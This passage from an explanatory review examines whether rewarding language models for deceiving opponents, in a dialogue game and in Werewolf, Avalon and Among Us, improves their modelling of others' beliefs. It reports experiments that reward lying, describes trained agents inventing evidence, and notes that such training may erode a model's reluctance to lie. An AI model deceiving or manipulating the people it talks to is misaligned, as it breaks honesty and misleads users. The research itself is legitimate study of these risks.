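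No experiment has directly compared deception training with conversation lessons in children, so it is unknown which improves theory of mind more. In the conversation programmes, children improved their theory of mind and applied it to an unfamiliar task without being rewarded for fooling anyone.

Practising deception can also fail to make people better at handling it. In the experiments in *Practicing deception does not make you better at handling it*, people guessed the shape of a rectangle from a partner's clues. They learned efficiently from a helpful partner. They could tell when a partner was unhelpful, but they struggled to learn that partner's strategy, even when they could practise being a deceptive partner themselves.

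### From children to language models

The children in the 2018 study probably didn't yet understand that people can hold false beliefs, since most of the slightly older children in Zhao and colleagues' study didn't. Learning to deceive may have helped them discover this. A language model has been trained on many stories about lies and mistakes, and it can usually predict where Sally will look for her marble. It doesn't need to learn that people can hold false beliefs, so an improvement like the children's tells us little about what deception training would do for it.

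A model's reading is more like the lessons that Gao and colleagues gave. Their pupils became better at explaining bluffs and persuasion after discussing them, without practising either. Deception training could give a model practice at using what it knows, which models need. In Ackerman's team game, for example, models almost always identified a teammate's false belief correctly when asked, but often failed to act on that knowledge. We can't tell from the 2018 study how much practice alone would help, because it combined practice with teaching.

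The control group's experience was the most like reinforcement learning. These children played for the same treats, but nobody explained how to win, and their theory of mind did not significantly improve. This isn't strong evidence against training models by reward, however. A child who always points to the popcorn never wins, so there is no successful deception to reinforce. A model already knows how to lie and will sometimes do so by chance, so reinforcement learning can reward those lies.

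Heyman, a psychologist who worked on the 2018 study, notes that young children often give away the truth by accident, so learning to lie also involves learning to control their faces and bodies. A model that writes text doesn't need that skill, but its developers may have trained it to be reluctant to lie, a problem that several MindGames teams encountered. If deception training weakened that reluctance, the model would win more often without understanding its opponents any better.

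A model can also play a game far more times than a child can in four days, which gives it more chances to find a rule, like "point to the empty hand", that lets it win without modelling beliefs.

Models have one advantage over children as subjects, which is that researchers can train identical copies of a model in different ways. A child can learn to deceive for the first time only once, and no two children are identical.

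## A dialogue experiment that rewarded fooling and belief accuracy separately

In April 2026, Xiao and colleagues trained copies of one language model, rewarding one copy for fooling an opponent, another for knowing what the opponent knew, and a third for both. Their experiment is the most direct test so far of whether rewarding deception improves theory of mind in language models.

### The game

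Each scenario describes an imaginary organisation with three levels. For example, there may be three companies with three divisions each and three teams in each division, which makes 27 possible jobs. In one scenario, Diana works in the quantum computing division of a company called NovaDynamics. The defender knows her company, division and team. The attacker has the same list of companies, divisions and teams, and may already know part of the answer. It asks questions to find out the rest, while the defender tries to convince it of a wrong answer.

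The defender isn't told how much the attacker knows, and the best lie depends on it:

- If the attacker knows nothing about Diana, the defender can say that she works at OmniCorp, another company on the list.
- If the attacker knows her company, the defender should confirm NovaDynamics and lie about her division.
- If the attacker knows her company and division, the defender should confirm both and lie about her team.

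The defender exposes its deception if it lies about something the attacker already knows, but it reveals part of the secret if it confirms something the attacker didn't know. The liar in the three-box example had a similar problem.

The attacker also keeps a trust score, which starts at 5. Evasive answers lower it, and contradictions usually lower it more. If it reaches 0, the attacker ends the conversation and the defender loses. While the score is 4 or 5, the attacker may reveal something it knows if the defender asks. The defender can learn a lot by asking early, but too many questions will use up the attacker's trust.

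Xiao and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash as the attacker and mainly trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, as the defender. They trained on 225 scenarios and tested on 75, running each test scenario twice, for 150 test conversations. About two-thirds of the test scenarios were hard ones, in which the attacker already knew something.

### The two rewards

After each conversation, a judging model reads the defender's private notes on the attacker's beliefs and extracts the defender's estimate of what the attacker knew at the start. The belief-accuracy reward is 1 if this estimate is correct and 0 otherwise. The fooling reward is 1 if the attacker leaves with a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. Xiao and colleagues judged the two separately, so a defender couldn't earn either reward just by earning the other.

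During training, the defender played each scenario eight times, and each conversation's reward was compared with the average of the eight. If two of the eight conversations fooled the attacker, the average was 0.25. The two successes were 0.75 above average and became more likely, while the six failures were 0.25 below it and became less likely. If all eight failed, the model learned nothing from that scenario. Before training, Qwen fooled the attacker in 13.2% of hard test conversations. If all hard scenarios were equally difficult, the chance of eight failures would be (1 − 0.132)⁸ ≈ 0.32, so the model would have learned nothing from about a third of them at first.

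The main measure of belief accuracy is also the belief-accuracy reward. It covers only what the attacker knew at the start, all of which was true, so a defender can score well without tracking any false beliefs. Xiao and colleagues also compared the defender's notes with the attacker's beliefs at every turn, including any false beliefs the defender had planted. They consider this second measure generous because it mainly penalises clear mistakes.

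### What each reward taught

This table shows the results for Qwen3-14B, averaged over three training runs for each method. The second row is for a model that learned by imitating its own successful conversations, without learning from its failures.

| Training | Correct about starting knowledge | Correct at each turn | Fooled attacker, hard scenarios | Fooled attacker, all scenarios | Average turns |
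|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 49.3% | 13.2% | 36.0% | 3.1 |
| Imitating successes | 33.8% | 48.3% | 12.5% | 35.6% | 3.1 |
| Fooling reward | 49.0% | 62.4% | 34.4% | 46.7% | 4.0 |
| Belief-accuracy reward | 53.3% | 65.5% | 40.6% | 43.6% | 4.7 |
| Both rewards | 58.7% | 64.9% | 42.4% | 51.3% | 4.6 |

The fooling reward raised accuracy about the attacker's starting knowledge by 13 points, although it did not depend on accuracy. This supports the claim that training a model to deceive improves its theory of mind within the training task. The untrained model scored 36.0%, about what a defender would score by always assuming that the attacker knew nothing, which was true in about a third of the scenarios. All three reward-trained models did clearly better. The fooling reward also raised accuracy at each turn by 13 points, so the improvement was not limited to the attacker's starting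 knowledge.

Imitating successful lies didn't help. Hard scenarios contributed only about 9 percentage points of the untrained model's 36% success rate, so most of its successes must have come from attackers who knew nothing. A model that copied those successes would mostly have copied lies that needed no knowledge of the listener.

Models trained with the belief-accuracy reward scored only 4.3 points higher on belief accuracy than models trained with the fooling reward, and the standard deviations across training runs were 2.9 and 1.7 points. Rewarding deception taught this skill almost as well as rewarding it directly, which is the study's best evidence in favour of deception training.

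The model that received both rewards was 5.3 points more accurate about the attacker's starting knowledge than the model that received only the belief-accuracy reward. The 95% confidence interval runs from −4.8 to 15.4, however, so the fooling reward may have added nothing. Adding the belief-accuracy reward to the fooling reward had a clearer benefit of 9.6 points, with an interval from 2.5 to 16.8.

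The belief-accuracy reward also had a cost. It produced more fooling than the fooling reward in hard scenarios but less overall, so it must have done worse against attackers who knew nothing. If exactly two-thirds of the scenarios were hard, its success rate against those attackers was

(43.6 − ⅔ × 40.6) ÷ ⅓ ≈ 50%.

The same calculation gives about 80% for the untrained model and 70% for the model trained with the fooling reward. An attacker that knows nothing has nothing to reveal, so questioning it only reduces its trust, but the model trained for belief accuracy may have kept asking anyway.

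### Results that change the ranking

The defender's prompt included advice on strategy, such as asking the attacker what it knows and choosing false answers from the shared list. Xiao and colleagues removed this advice and trained the model again. Without the advice, the model was right about the attacker's starting knowledge 26.0% of the time before training. Training with the belief-accuracy reward raised this to 29.3%, and training with the fooling reward raised it to 39.3%. The fooling reward therefore improved belief accuracy more than the reward that directly targeted it.

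With 150 conversations per model, the margin of error on a difference between two models is about 11 points, so this reversal could be due to chance. If it is real, one untested explanation is that a lie can reveal what the attacker knows. An attacker who objects when the defender says "OmniCorp" probably knows where Diana really works. A model rewarded for fooling others has a reason to try many lies, and it may learn from the reactions. A model rewarded only for belief accuracy could learn the same thing by asking, but without the advice it may not have asked often enough to discover this.

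The researchers also tested the trained models against three attackers not used in training, all of them Gemini 3 Flash with altered instructions. The cross-examiner revisits earlier answers from a different angle to check that they are consistent. The deception-aware attacker has a list of tricks defenders use. The bluffing attacker has the same list and also pretends to know things it doesn't. This table shows how often each defender was right about what the attacker knew at the start.

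| Attacker | Untrained | Fooling reward | Belief-accuracy reward | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.0% | 49.0% | 53.3% | 58.7% |
| Cross-examiner | 40.7% | 56.0% | 51.3% | 56.0% |
| Deception-aware | 40.7% | 52.7% | 52.0% | 54.0% |
| Bluffing | 22.7% | 34.7% | 32.7% | 28.7% |

The gains mostly carried over to the three new attackers. Models trained with the fooling reward did slightly better against each one than models trained with the belief-accuracy reward, by less than 5 points. Together with the original results, this suggests that the two rewards were about equally effective for training the skill.

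Every defender struggled against the bluffing attacker, whose made-up answers made questions less useful. A defender that always assumed the attacker knew nothing would have been right about a third of the time, and only one trained model did better, by a small margin.

Xiao and colleagues also used both rewards to train a defender against the bluffing attacker. The trained defender fooled that attacker in 34.4% of hard scenarios, compared with 19.8% for the untrained model. But its accuracy in judging what the attacker knew at the start rose only from 22.7% to 25.3%. A model can therefore get much better at fooling informed opponents while hardly improving at working out what they know.

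Results from a second model, Ministral-3-14B, supported the original ranking. Its accuracy about the attacker's starting knowledge rose from 42.0% before training to 60.7% with the fooling reward and 72.0% with the belief-accuracy reward. Its fooling rate in hard scenarios rose from 11.5% to 57.3% with the fooling reward and 62.5% with the belief-accuracy reward. The researchers also rewarded this model for short, correctly formatted replies, which may explain some of its improvement over the untrained version but not the difference between the two rewards. They warn that its training was less stable than Qwen's.

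### When lying depends on knowing the listener

To measure how much knowing the attacker's beliefs helps a model deceive, Xiao and colleagues told the untrained Qwen model exactly what the attacker knew at the start and changed nothing else. Its fooling rate in hard scenarios rose from 16.7% to 59.4%. For Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger model, the rate across all scenarios rose from 58.7% to 99.3%.

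Almost all of Gemini's failures therefore came from not knowing what the attacker knew. Even with this information, Qwen failed in four out of ten hard scenarios, which is another example of the gap between literal and functional theory of mind. For both models, training to fool this attacker strongly rewards finding out what the attacker knows.

Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, found a similar effect in a game with no conversation. GPT-5.4 played repeated rounds of hide-and-seek, in which two players each choose one of two options. The seeker wins if the choices match, and the hider wins if they differ. The opponents were programs whose beliefs the researchers could read directly. When told what its opponent believed, GPT-5.4 picked the best move in 96.3% of 54 decisions, compared with 66.7% when it had only the history of the game.

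But knowing the listener's beliefs doesn't help every liar. In an early version of Xiao and colleagues' task, the attacker had no list of possible answers, so the defender could invent a company the attacker couldn't check. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash fooled the attacker every time without any training, and Qwen3-32B did so 85.7% of the time. These Gemini models would learn nothing from a fooling reward in that version, since every conversation would earn the same reward. Lying requires modelling the listener's beliefs only when the listener can check the lie against something they know, so rewarding a model for lies that nobody could check would train it to deceive without giving it any reason to think about the listener.

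Cooperation can also depend on knowing the other party's beliefs. In *BEDA*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in one game of deception and one of cooperation. They trained a small separate program to estimate what the other player knew, and did not change the language model that did the talking. In the first game, a keeper tries to make a burglar open the wrong container, and the program picks facts the burglar probably doesn't know. In the second, two players each have a list of friends and must find the one they share, and the program picks facts both players probably know. As a control, they replaced the program's estimates with random ones.

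Averaged over seven language models, accurate estimates raised success at misleading the burglar by 9.5 points compared with random ones. In the friends game, the difference averaged 22 points over five models. Each of the three models that played both games also benefited more from accurate estimates when cooperating. The games differ in many ways, and an error could do more damage in the friends game because both players used the estimates. Still, the result counts against the idea that deception always creates the greater need to know what someone else believes. In these games, rewarding successful cooperation would have given a model at least as much reason to learn to estimate beliefs as rewarding deception.

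### Asking questions or drawing inferences

The trained defenders' conversations averaged 4.0 to 4.7 turns, compared with 3.1 for the untrained defender. They may have become better at questioning the attacker rather than at inferring what it knew. In one successful conversation, the defender asked the attacker what it already knew about an employee named Chloe. The attacker said it had heard that she was in the Quantum Systems division, and the defender confirmed this and lied about her department. The judging model gives priority to the defender's later notes, so a defender could earn the belief-accuracy reward by asking a question and writing down the answer.

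Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that the belief-accuracy reward encouraged questioning. A model trained with this reward for 50% longer than usual ended up always asking questions. It was right about the attacker's starting knowledge 50.7% of the time, but it fooled the attacker in only 26.0% of conversations, 10 percentage points fewer than before any training.

The researchers also describe a case that looks more like inference. The attacker had information that Leo worked at SityCorp. The defender, trained with both rewards, first named the two other companies on the list, and the attacker replied that neither fitted its information. The defender then said that Leo worked in SityCorp's Cybersecurity division, which was the right company but the wrong division, and the attacker eventually believed it.

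Only SityCorp was left, so the defender could have worked out by elimination that the attacker already knew the company. But just before naming SityCorp, the defender wrote that it should keep "avoiding the true company", and it never recorded in its notes that the attacker had known the company all along. The lie worked, but it is doubtful that the defender understood what the attacker knew.

Asking good questions is a valuable social skill, and o3 seemed to lack it in the persuasion task that Moore and colleagues designed. But an honest assistant can practise it just as easily as a deceptive one. If the defenders mainly learned to ask questions, their improvement is no particular reason to train models to deceive.

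Researchers could separate the two explanations with a fixed-history test, in which every model reads the same recorded conversation and then states what the other party believes. The model can't ask anything, so better questioning can't raise its score. Xie and colleagues used this kind of test in their hide-and-seek game. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on examples of good moves, which greatly improved its results in both roles against an opponent that models how others learn. Then they gave one of the trained models six recorded games and asked what the opponent believed at each point. Its estimates had a mean squared error of 0.016, which is worse than the 0.011 it would have got by always guessing 50%.

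Six recorded games are too few to support firm conclusions, and this model learned from examples of good moves instead of a reward for fooling anyone. But the result shows why researchers should give Xiao and colleagues' defenders the same kind of test, using conversations recorded before training. If the defenders trained with the fooling reward were better than the untrained model at saying what the attackers in those conversations knew, they would have learned to infer it.

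### What the comparison leaves out

All the defenders, including the one trained only for belief accuracy, had instructions to mislead the attacker. Each model was supposed to deceive in about 1,800 training conversations, eight in each of 225 scenarios. The experiment therefore compares two ways of rewarding a deceiver. It can't show whether deception training works better than honest training, because no model had honest training.

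The missing control could use the same imaginary organisations. The model might help a colleague who is authorised to know where Diana works but has incomplete or outdated information. The model could succeed by reciting Diana's company, division and team without thinking about the colleague at all, so the rules would have to prevent this, perhaps by letting the model correct only one detail per conversation. It would then earn its reward by working out which detail the colleague had wrong. The colleague would also have to be as forthcoming and as quick to lose trust as the attacker is.

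Xiao and colleagues tested their models only in this game, not on false-belief stories, in hidden-role games or in conversations with an honest partner. The three unfamiliar attackers are a limited test of transfer because they used the same underlying model, the same kind of scenario and most of the same instructions.

Those instructions seem to matter more than the attacker's general ability. When the researchers replaced Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-5.4 as the attacker but kept the original instructions, the untrained defender fooled the attacker 50.7% of the time, up from 36.0%. A model trained in this game could therefore have learned habits that suit these instructions, such as expecting a trusting stranger to reveal what they know when asked.

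The defenders also wrote a note estimating the attacker's beliefs before every reply, whichever reward they received. The fooling reward could therefore reinforce useful notes along with the lies that followed them. A model trained to win at Werewolf might not write such notes about other players, so it might not improve in the same way. To find out how much the notes contributed, researchers could train another copy with the fooling reward but without notes, and ask it about the attacker's beliefs only in the final test.

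### Better belief modelling also made models better at deceiving

Training Qwen with the belief-accuracy reward, which gave no credit for fooling anyone, raised its fooling rate in hard scenarios from 13.2% to 40.6%. This was higher than the rate after training with the fooling reward. A model can therefore become better at deception even when its training doesn't reward it for deceiving.

Lessons about mental states had a similar effect on the three-year-olds in *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, but those children, unlike Qwen, weren't told to lie. The Qwen results show that training for belief accuracy can make a model better at deceiving when told to, but they don't show that it makes the model more inclined to lie unprompted.

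Some of Qwen's improvement could have come from practising misleading people throughout its training. Li and colleagues' burglar game rules out this explanation for the models that talked to the burglar, since they received no training in the experiment. They misled the burglar more often because a separate program gave them better estimates of what the burglar knew. GPT-4.1-nano's success rate rose from 52.7% to 73.3%.

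A developer who trains an assistant to understand its users better should therefore check whether it has become better at misleading them. Honest training may still be safer, because it doesn't directly reward lying.

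## Training on hidden-role games such as Werewolf and Avalon

The defender in Xiao and colleagues' experiment had one listener and one secret. A deceiver in a hidden-role game has several listeners who also talk to one another, so the game could offer more practice at modelling what others believe. Researchers have trained models on several of these games, and what the models learned depended heavily on the reward.

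In Werewolf, the villagers win by voting out every werewolf, and the werewolves win once they equal or outnumber the villagers. One Night Werewolf shortens the game to a single discussion and vote.

Avalon has missions instead of Werewolf's killings. In a six-player game, four players are good and two are evil. Each round, a leader proposes a team and everyone votes on it. The members of an approved team then secretly choose to support or sabotage the mission, and one saboteur is enough to make it fail. Evil wins after three failed missions. If three missions succeed, the good side wins unless the Assassin, an evil player, can identify Merlin, a good player who knows from the start who is evil. Merlin therefore has to use this knowledge without revealing that he has it.

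### Rewarding only wins

Zhang and colleagues trained open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on hidden-role games. In their first experiment, one trained model played with untrained models, taking both honest and dishonest roles, and received a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. This table shows its average reward in six games.

| Game | Average over training | End of training | Other details |
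|---|---|---|---|
| Secret Hitler | 0.61 | 0.63 | Highest final reward of the six |
| One Night Werewolf | 0.52 | Close to its starting value | No sustained rise |
| Deception: Murder in Hong Kong | 0.48 | 0.50 | Peaked near 0.75 |
| Spyfall | 0.40 | 0.50 | Mostly flat |
| Avalon | 0.25 | 0.39 | Started near 0.23 |
| Werewolf | Not reported | 0.38 | Peaked near 0.88 |

The model learned to win at Werewolf but later lost that ability. It improved at Avalon, but its average reward during training was 0.25, so it spent most of that time close to its starting level. Its high score in Secret Hitler may only mean that the game was easier to win, since its final reward was barely above its average during training.

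The training method helps to explain this. As in Xiao and colleagues' experiment, the researchers compared each game's reward with the average for its group. When a group contained both wins and losses, training made everything the model wrote in the losing games less likely. Suppose the model correctly accused a werewolf in one of those games, but the other villagers voted out an innocent player instead. Training would still discourage the accusation.

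Other researchers have run into the same problem. In *Multi-agent KTO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on Werewolf by marking moves as good or bad. When they judged each move separately, a 14-billion-parameter model won 54.5% of its test games. When they instead marked every move as good in a won game and bad in a lost one, it won 45.8%, down from 49.6% before this training. In the MindGames contest, the team that won both divisions for games other than Mafia rewarded only decisions with observable consequences. According to *MINDGAMES*, the team's 8-billion-parameter model finished ahead of a prompted GPT-5.

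Rewarding wins can make a model lose a social skill it already has. Sarkar and colleagues first taught a model to identify the impostor in their version of Among Us, then trained it with rewards for winning and completing tasks. It soon voted for every player with equal probability. Models trained with these rewards still won far more often than untrained ones, because crewmates can also win by finishing their tasks.

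### Rewarding role inference

Zhang and colleagues next trained a model to work out hidden roles by reading part of a transcript, without playing the game itself. They rewarded it for correctly labelling each player good or evil in Avalon and for naming the werewolves in Werewolf. This table shows accuracy early and late in training.

| Model | Avalon | Werewolf |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 → 0.78 | 0.46 → 0.65 |
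| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.65 → 0.71 | 0.47 → 0.65 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.62 → 0.70 | 0.33 → 0.44 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.58 → 0.69 | 0.29 → 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-7B | No final result | 0.29 → 0.38 |

Every completed run improved, and four repeat runs of the Werewolf task gained between 15 and 36 percentage points. The models didn't need to write longer answers to improve.

Some of the gain in Avalon could have come from learning how many evil players there are. In a game with four good players and two evil ones, a model that calls everyone good is right 67% of the time, which is better than any of these models did at the start. A related problem appeared in early runs with DeepSeek-7B, where some versions of the reward traded accuracy on good players against success at finding evil ones.

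But the trained Qwen2.5-7B also made better use of evidence. During training, its accuracy after the first mission rose from 0.58 to 0.71, and its accuracy after the second rose from 0.48 to 0.85. Knowing that most players are good would help equally after either mission, so the higher accuracy after the second suggests that the model had learned from the votes and results. Similarly, the model's score for naming the werewolves in Werewolf, which penalises both missed werewolves and false accusations, rose during training by about 0.11 for the first day and 0.41 for the third.

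All these figures come from the training runs, so they show that models can learn the task, not that the skill transfers.

### An observer, an Assassin and a Minion

A model doesn't deceive anyone by reading transcripts, but Zhang and colleagues also trained models in two roles on the dishonest side, the Assassin in Avalon and the Minion in One Night Werewolf. The Minion knows who the werewolf is and wins if the werewolf survives the vote.

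| Role in training | Reward | Does it deceive? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer of Avalon or Werewolf | Naming hidden roles correctly | No | Accuracy rose by 6 to 23 points |
| Assassin | Winning the game | It may, but it learned to say little | Its win rate rose steadily |
| Minion | Steering votes to an innocent player | Yes | Votes for its target rose by 2 to 29 points |

Rewarding a model for winning can work when one decision largely settles the game, as it does for the Assassin in Avalon. The researchers trained a separate model for each of four roles, and only the Assassin improved clearly and steadily. It also began to write much shorter replies, often just agreeing with the group during missions and concentrating on the final guess. An ordinary evil player also has to deceive the good side and earned the same reward for winning, but it showed no such improvement, so being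 on the deceiving side was not enough by itself.

Finding Merlin is closer to belief modelling than finding a werewolf is, because Merlin differs from the other good players in what he knows. If a player keeps rejecting teams that contain evil members before any mission has exposed them, that player may be Merlin. The Assassin probably became better at finding Merlin, but Zhang and colleagues report its win rate, not how often it named Merlin correctly, and it can also win when three missions fail.

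The Minion's training is the closest of the three to deception training. The Minion picked an innocent player during the discussion and earned more reward when the others voted for that player instead of the werewolf. DeepSeek-7B improved most, with votes for its chosen target rising by 28.7 percentage points and the werewolf team's win rate by 48. Votes for the chosen target rose by 11.8 points with Qwen2.5-7B and by between 2 and 6 with the other three models.

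These gains could mean that a Minion had learned what the other players suspected, or only that it had learned to accuse people more forcefully. Qwen2.5-7B's messages also became much longer, which fits either explanation. The researchers could have tested this by giving the Minion the observer's transcripts before and after training, but they do not report doing so. They also did not test any of their models on an outside theory-of-mind benchmark.

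The clearest gains in reading other players therefore came without a reward for deceiving. But the observer had practised the same skill that the researchers measured, and the three roles involved different games and rewards. The experiment shows that models can learn to read roles without deceiving anyone, but it doesn't show that they would have learned less by deceiving. Rewarding models for fooling others improved belief accuracy in Xiao and colleagues' dialogues, so it might have done so here too.

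Models can also be trained to influence others without being rewarded for lying. In another Avalon task, a model wrote one message about a proposed team, and the other players voted once before reading it and again afterward. The model earned more reward when the message moved votes in the intended direction, and the message did not have to be false. All five models improved, by 11 to 21 points, which was more consistent than the Minion's progress.

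Models can also learn from deceiving without any change to their weights. In *Triadic Werewolf*, a Jester, who wins by being voted out, wrote down lessons after each game and read them before the next. DeepSeek-V3.1's Jester won three games out of ten without these notes and seven out of ten with them. One lesson was to deflect from the group's main suspect to look like a werewolf, but only once that suspect was gone, because doing so earlier would make the Jester look like a villager. This involves thinking about how others will interpret an action. The lessons gave GPT-4.1's Jester no advantage in ten games per condition, but they raised its win rate from 62.5% to 93.3% in a larger test, with about 30 games per condition and roles reassigned at random for each game. He et al. found more mixed results when models wrote strategy guides after playing against copies of themselves.

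### Training the honest side

Sarkar and colleagues rewarded crewmates for both identifying the impostor and helping others to do so. Before and after each message, every crewmate stated how likely it was to vote for each player. The reward for speaking was

reward = total belief in the true impostor after the message − total before it.

If three crewmates assigned probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to the true impostor before the message and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4 afterwards, the speaker's reward would be 1.3 − 0.9 = 0.4. A separate part of the training taught crewmates to assign a higher probability to the true impostor.

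Crewmates with all this training won twice as often as those rewarded only for winning and completing tasks. Most of the improvement came from learning to identify the impostor, and the reward for speaking added relatively little. The crewmates mostly learned to name a suspect and cite what they had seen, though they sometimes invented the evidence. The reward encouraged them to move others towards the truth but did not require them to tell it, so even training a model to play the honest side in this way can teach it to lie.

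The researchers trained impostors with the crewmates' speaking reward reversed, so impostors gained when crewmates became less certain of the truth. This is close to the matched control needed to test the comparative version of the claim, because both sides used the same kind of model in the same game. But only the crewmates were trained directly to identify the impostor, and the researchers compared the two sides by who won, not by how well they modelled beliefs.

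Honest players can also learn to win without working out what anyone else is thinking. When all the crewmates trained together, they sometimes learned to stay silent and vote out whoever spoke, since that would be the impostor. Sometimes they learned to wait in the starting room and vote out anyone who left. Crewmates using these conventions won nearly every game until the impostors adapted. Sarkar and colleagues prevented the conventions by always including one crewmate that was no longer learning, so the others couldn't rely on every crewmate following them.

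#### Joint training in Werewolf and Avalon

Zhang and colleagues used a similar combination of rewards. Before training, they tested whether instructions alone helped models on the honest side of Werewolf. They asked the models to state their beliefs about players' roles, plan how to influence the other players, or do both. Doing both raised all five models' win rates, by 3 to 13 percentage points. Planning without stating beliefs helped four of the models slightly or moderately but lowered Qwen3-4B's win rate from 21% to 12%, perhaps because that model persuaded others to vote to eliminate the wrong player.

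Adding components to an agent does not always help if its model is untrained. One MindGames team added a component for memory and deduction to its Mafia agent, and the win rate fell from 25% to 16.7%. After the team trained the model on examples of a stronger model's play, the same design won 45% of its games.

For the full games, Zhang and colleagues trained every player on the honest side at once. They rewarded accurate beliefs about roles, influence on the group's decisions, and useful events such as voting out a werewolf, and they penalized invalid answers and revealing secret information. The win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100% in six-player Werewolf, from about 10% to at least 95% in nine-player Werewolf, and from near zero to 65–75% in Avalon.

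The researchers treat the win rate as a separate test because the reward did not include winning. But villagers win Werewolf by voting out werewolves, and the model was rewarded for doing that. The reward therefore trained the model toward nearly the same goal as winning, though it gave earlier and more precise feedback than a final win or loss.

The trained model then played the honest side of nine-player Werewolf in 100 games against each of nine different models. Its win rate ranged from 72% against Kimi-K2.5 to 96% against Qwen3-4B. Small models weren't the only ones it beat often, as it won 94% of its games against Qwen3.7-Max. Its role-reading score ranged from 0.52 to 0.64, where 1 would mean naming exactly the right werewolves every time.

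Those moderate scores alongside such high win rates suggest that coordination contributed much of the success. Although the opponents were unfamiliar, the teammates were always copies of the same trained model. If the copies had learned to recognise one another's style or follow the same voting habit, they might have kept coordinating even against new werewolves. Zhang and colleagues could test this by replacing some of the villagers with other models, much as Sarkar and colleagues did during training.

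Ratings of complete games give some further evidence of better play. Evaluators saw everyone's role and the honest players' private notes, but did not know whether those players had received the training. This table shows average scores out of 5, from 89 ratings of each version.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Overall value | 1.43 | 2.52 |
| Reading other players | 1.35 | 2.25 |
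| Influence and coordination | 1.54 | 2.70 |
| Correct strategy | 1.21 | 2.38 |
| Human-like play | 1.64 | 2.00 |

The evaluators were told to judge whether beliefs fitted the evidence, not just who won. In 74 matched pairs of games, they rated the trained model's reading higher in 32, equal in 34 and lower in 8. The scores were low, and none reached the middle of the scale. The paper describes the evaluators as human, but it also refers to a "scalable evaluator" that overlapped with Qwen3.7-Plus, one of the opponents, which suggests that a language model supplied some of the ratings. The results were much the same without the games against that opponent.

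### Inferring a role and modelling a belief

Even if the honest players learned to identify other players' roles, they may not have learned to model beliefs, because a player can sometimes deduce a role without considering what anyone thinks.

*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Avalon. Two of five players are evil. Alice and Bob go on a mission that fails, and then Carol and Dave go on another, which also fails. Each pair must contain at least one evil player, and there are only two evil players, so Eve must be good. This is a counting puzzle, and the same reasoning would work for five machines, two of them faulty.

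The researchers built an Avalon player around this kind of reasoning. A small neural network, trained on more than 100,000 games without their dialogue, estimated roles from the teams, votes and mission results. A second component made the estimates add up to exactly two evil players. The language model wrote the messages and judged whether the conversation should raise or lower suspicion of each player. The system won 75% of its games on the good side against other programs, slightly more than the much larger DeepSeek-R1 did, and 67% against people. The network could learn which votes usually come from evil players without representing what players believe, even though votes partly reflect those beliefs.

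Sarkar and colleagues trained one of their models, with 1.5 billion parameters, on games in which the players moved at random and their conversation came from an untrained model. Its accuracy at naming the impostor rose from 20% to 62%. Since no player was following a plan, the model must have learned mainly from evidence such as who had been near a killing.

A high win rate on the honest side can have a similarly simple explanation. In *Triadic Werewolf*, GPT-4.1's villagers won all 11 games in which only the werewolves had something to hide. They won 35% of games that also included a Jester, who wins by being voted out. Voting out the most suspicious player works in ordinary Werewolf but can be a mistake when a Jester is playing. GPT-4.1's werewolves also made this mistake, voting out the Jester on the first day in 60% to 70% of games. Zhang and colleagues trained their villagers on games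 without a Jester, so those villagers could have learned to vote for suspicious players without learning to reason about motives.

The researchers could test belief modelling with the transcripts they already have by asking the model whom a player, Ann, suspects, rather than who the werewolf is, at moments when Ann is wrong. If the baker is the werewolf but Ann suspects Bob, a model that answers "the baker" has identified the werewolf but not Ann's suspect. The researchers could check the answer against a private statement from Ann, since her vote might be a bluff.

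### Better play without better reading

Ye and colleagues' experiment helps test whether playing both sides makes a model better at reading other players. Their 72-billion-parameter model first learned to imitate expert players who had written down their reasoning in 331 Werewolf games, with extra practice at predicting roles. It then played many games in both honest and dishonest roles against a varied group of models. When it played a werewolf, for example, a speech that got it voted out counted as bad.

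The researchers tested the model on 51 games between people, none of which had been used in training. This table shows its results on those games at each stage and its average win rate against other models.

| Model | Correct side for each player | Votes for a werewolf | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any Werewolf training | 63.9% | 66.5% | Not reported |
| After imitating experts | 79.3% | 71.1% | 54.6% |
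| After playing both sides | 78.4% | 73.8% | 61.0% |
| Expert players | 76.1% | 76.7% | Not reported |

Playing raised the model's win rate by more than six points but did not improve its judgement of who was on which side. It did become better at deceiving. When it played the werewolves, its GPT-4o opponents made more mistakes on every reported measure, including protecting werewolves and poisoning villagers.

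The imitation stage had already made the model more accurate than the experts, so it may have had little left to learn about roles from playing. The test also included no questions about what anyone believed. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that a model that wins more at Werewolf must understand the other players better. The improvement in play carried over to a very similar game, a version of Werewolf with a new role, where the win rate was 56.3%, compared with 50.7% for the model that had only imitated experts.

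In *GIFT*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) went further by training models on a hidden-role game and then testing them on outside benchmarks. In their game, Who's the Spy, one player (the spy) secretly has a different word from everyone else, and the players describe their words and vote on who the spy is. The researchers trained other copies of the same models on mathematics, noughts and crosses, and simple strategy games in which players choose moves from a table of payoffs. This table shows accuracy on a benchmark they label "Social".

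| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.64% | 75.44% |
| Who's the Spy | 60.70% | 74.92% |
| Mathematics | 65.92% | 75.90% |
| Noughts and crosses | 64.12% | 76.41% |
| Simple strategy games | 64.12% | 76.20% |

The small model's score rose from 28% to 61% after hidden-role training, but training on mathematics, which involves no other players, raised it even more. The rise is therefore not strong evidence that hidden-role games teach social understanding. The small model probably learned something general, such as how to answer in the expected format. For the larger model, no kind of training changed the score by more than one point, and Who's the Spy gave the lowest result.

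Both models improved at the game itself. The small model's success rate rose from 2% to 33%, and the larger one's from 25% to 37%. The benchmark score doesn't measure belief modelling separately, so an improvement in that skill alone could have gone unnoticed. Lyu and colleagues also added Who's the Spy to a mixture of mathematics and the other two games. This changed the "Social" score by between −1.2 and +2.4 points, depending on the model and training method.

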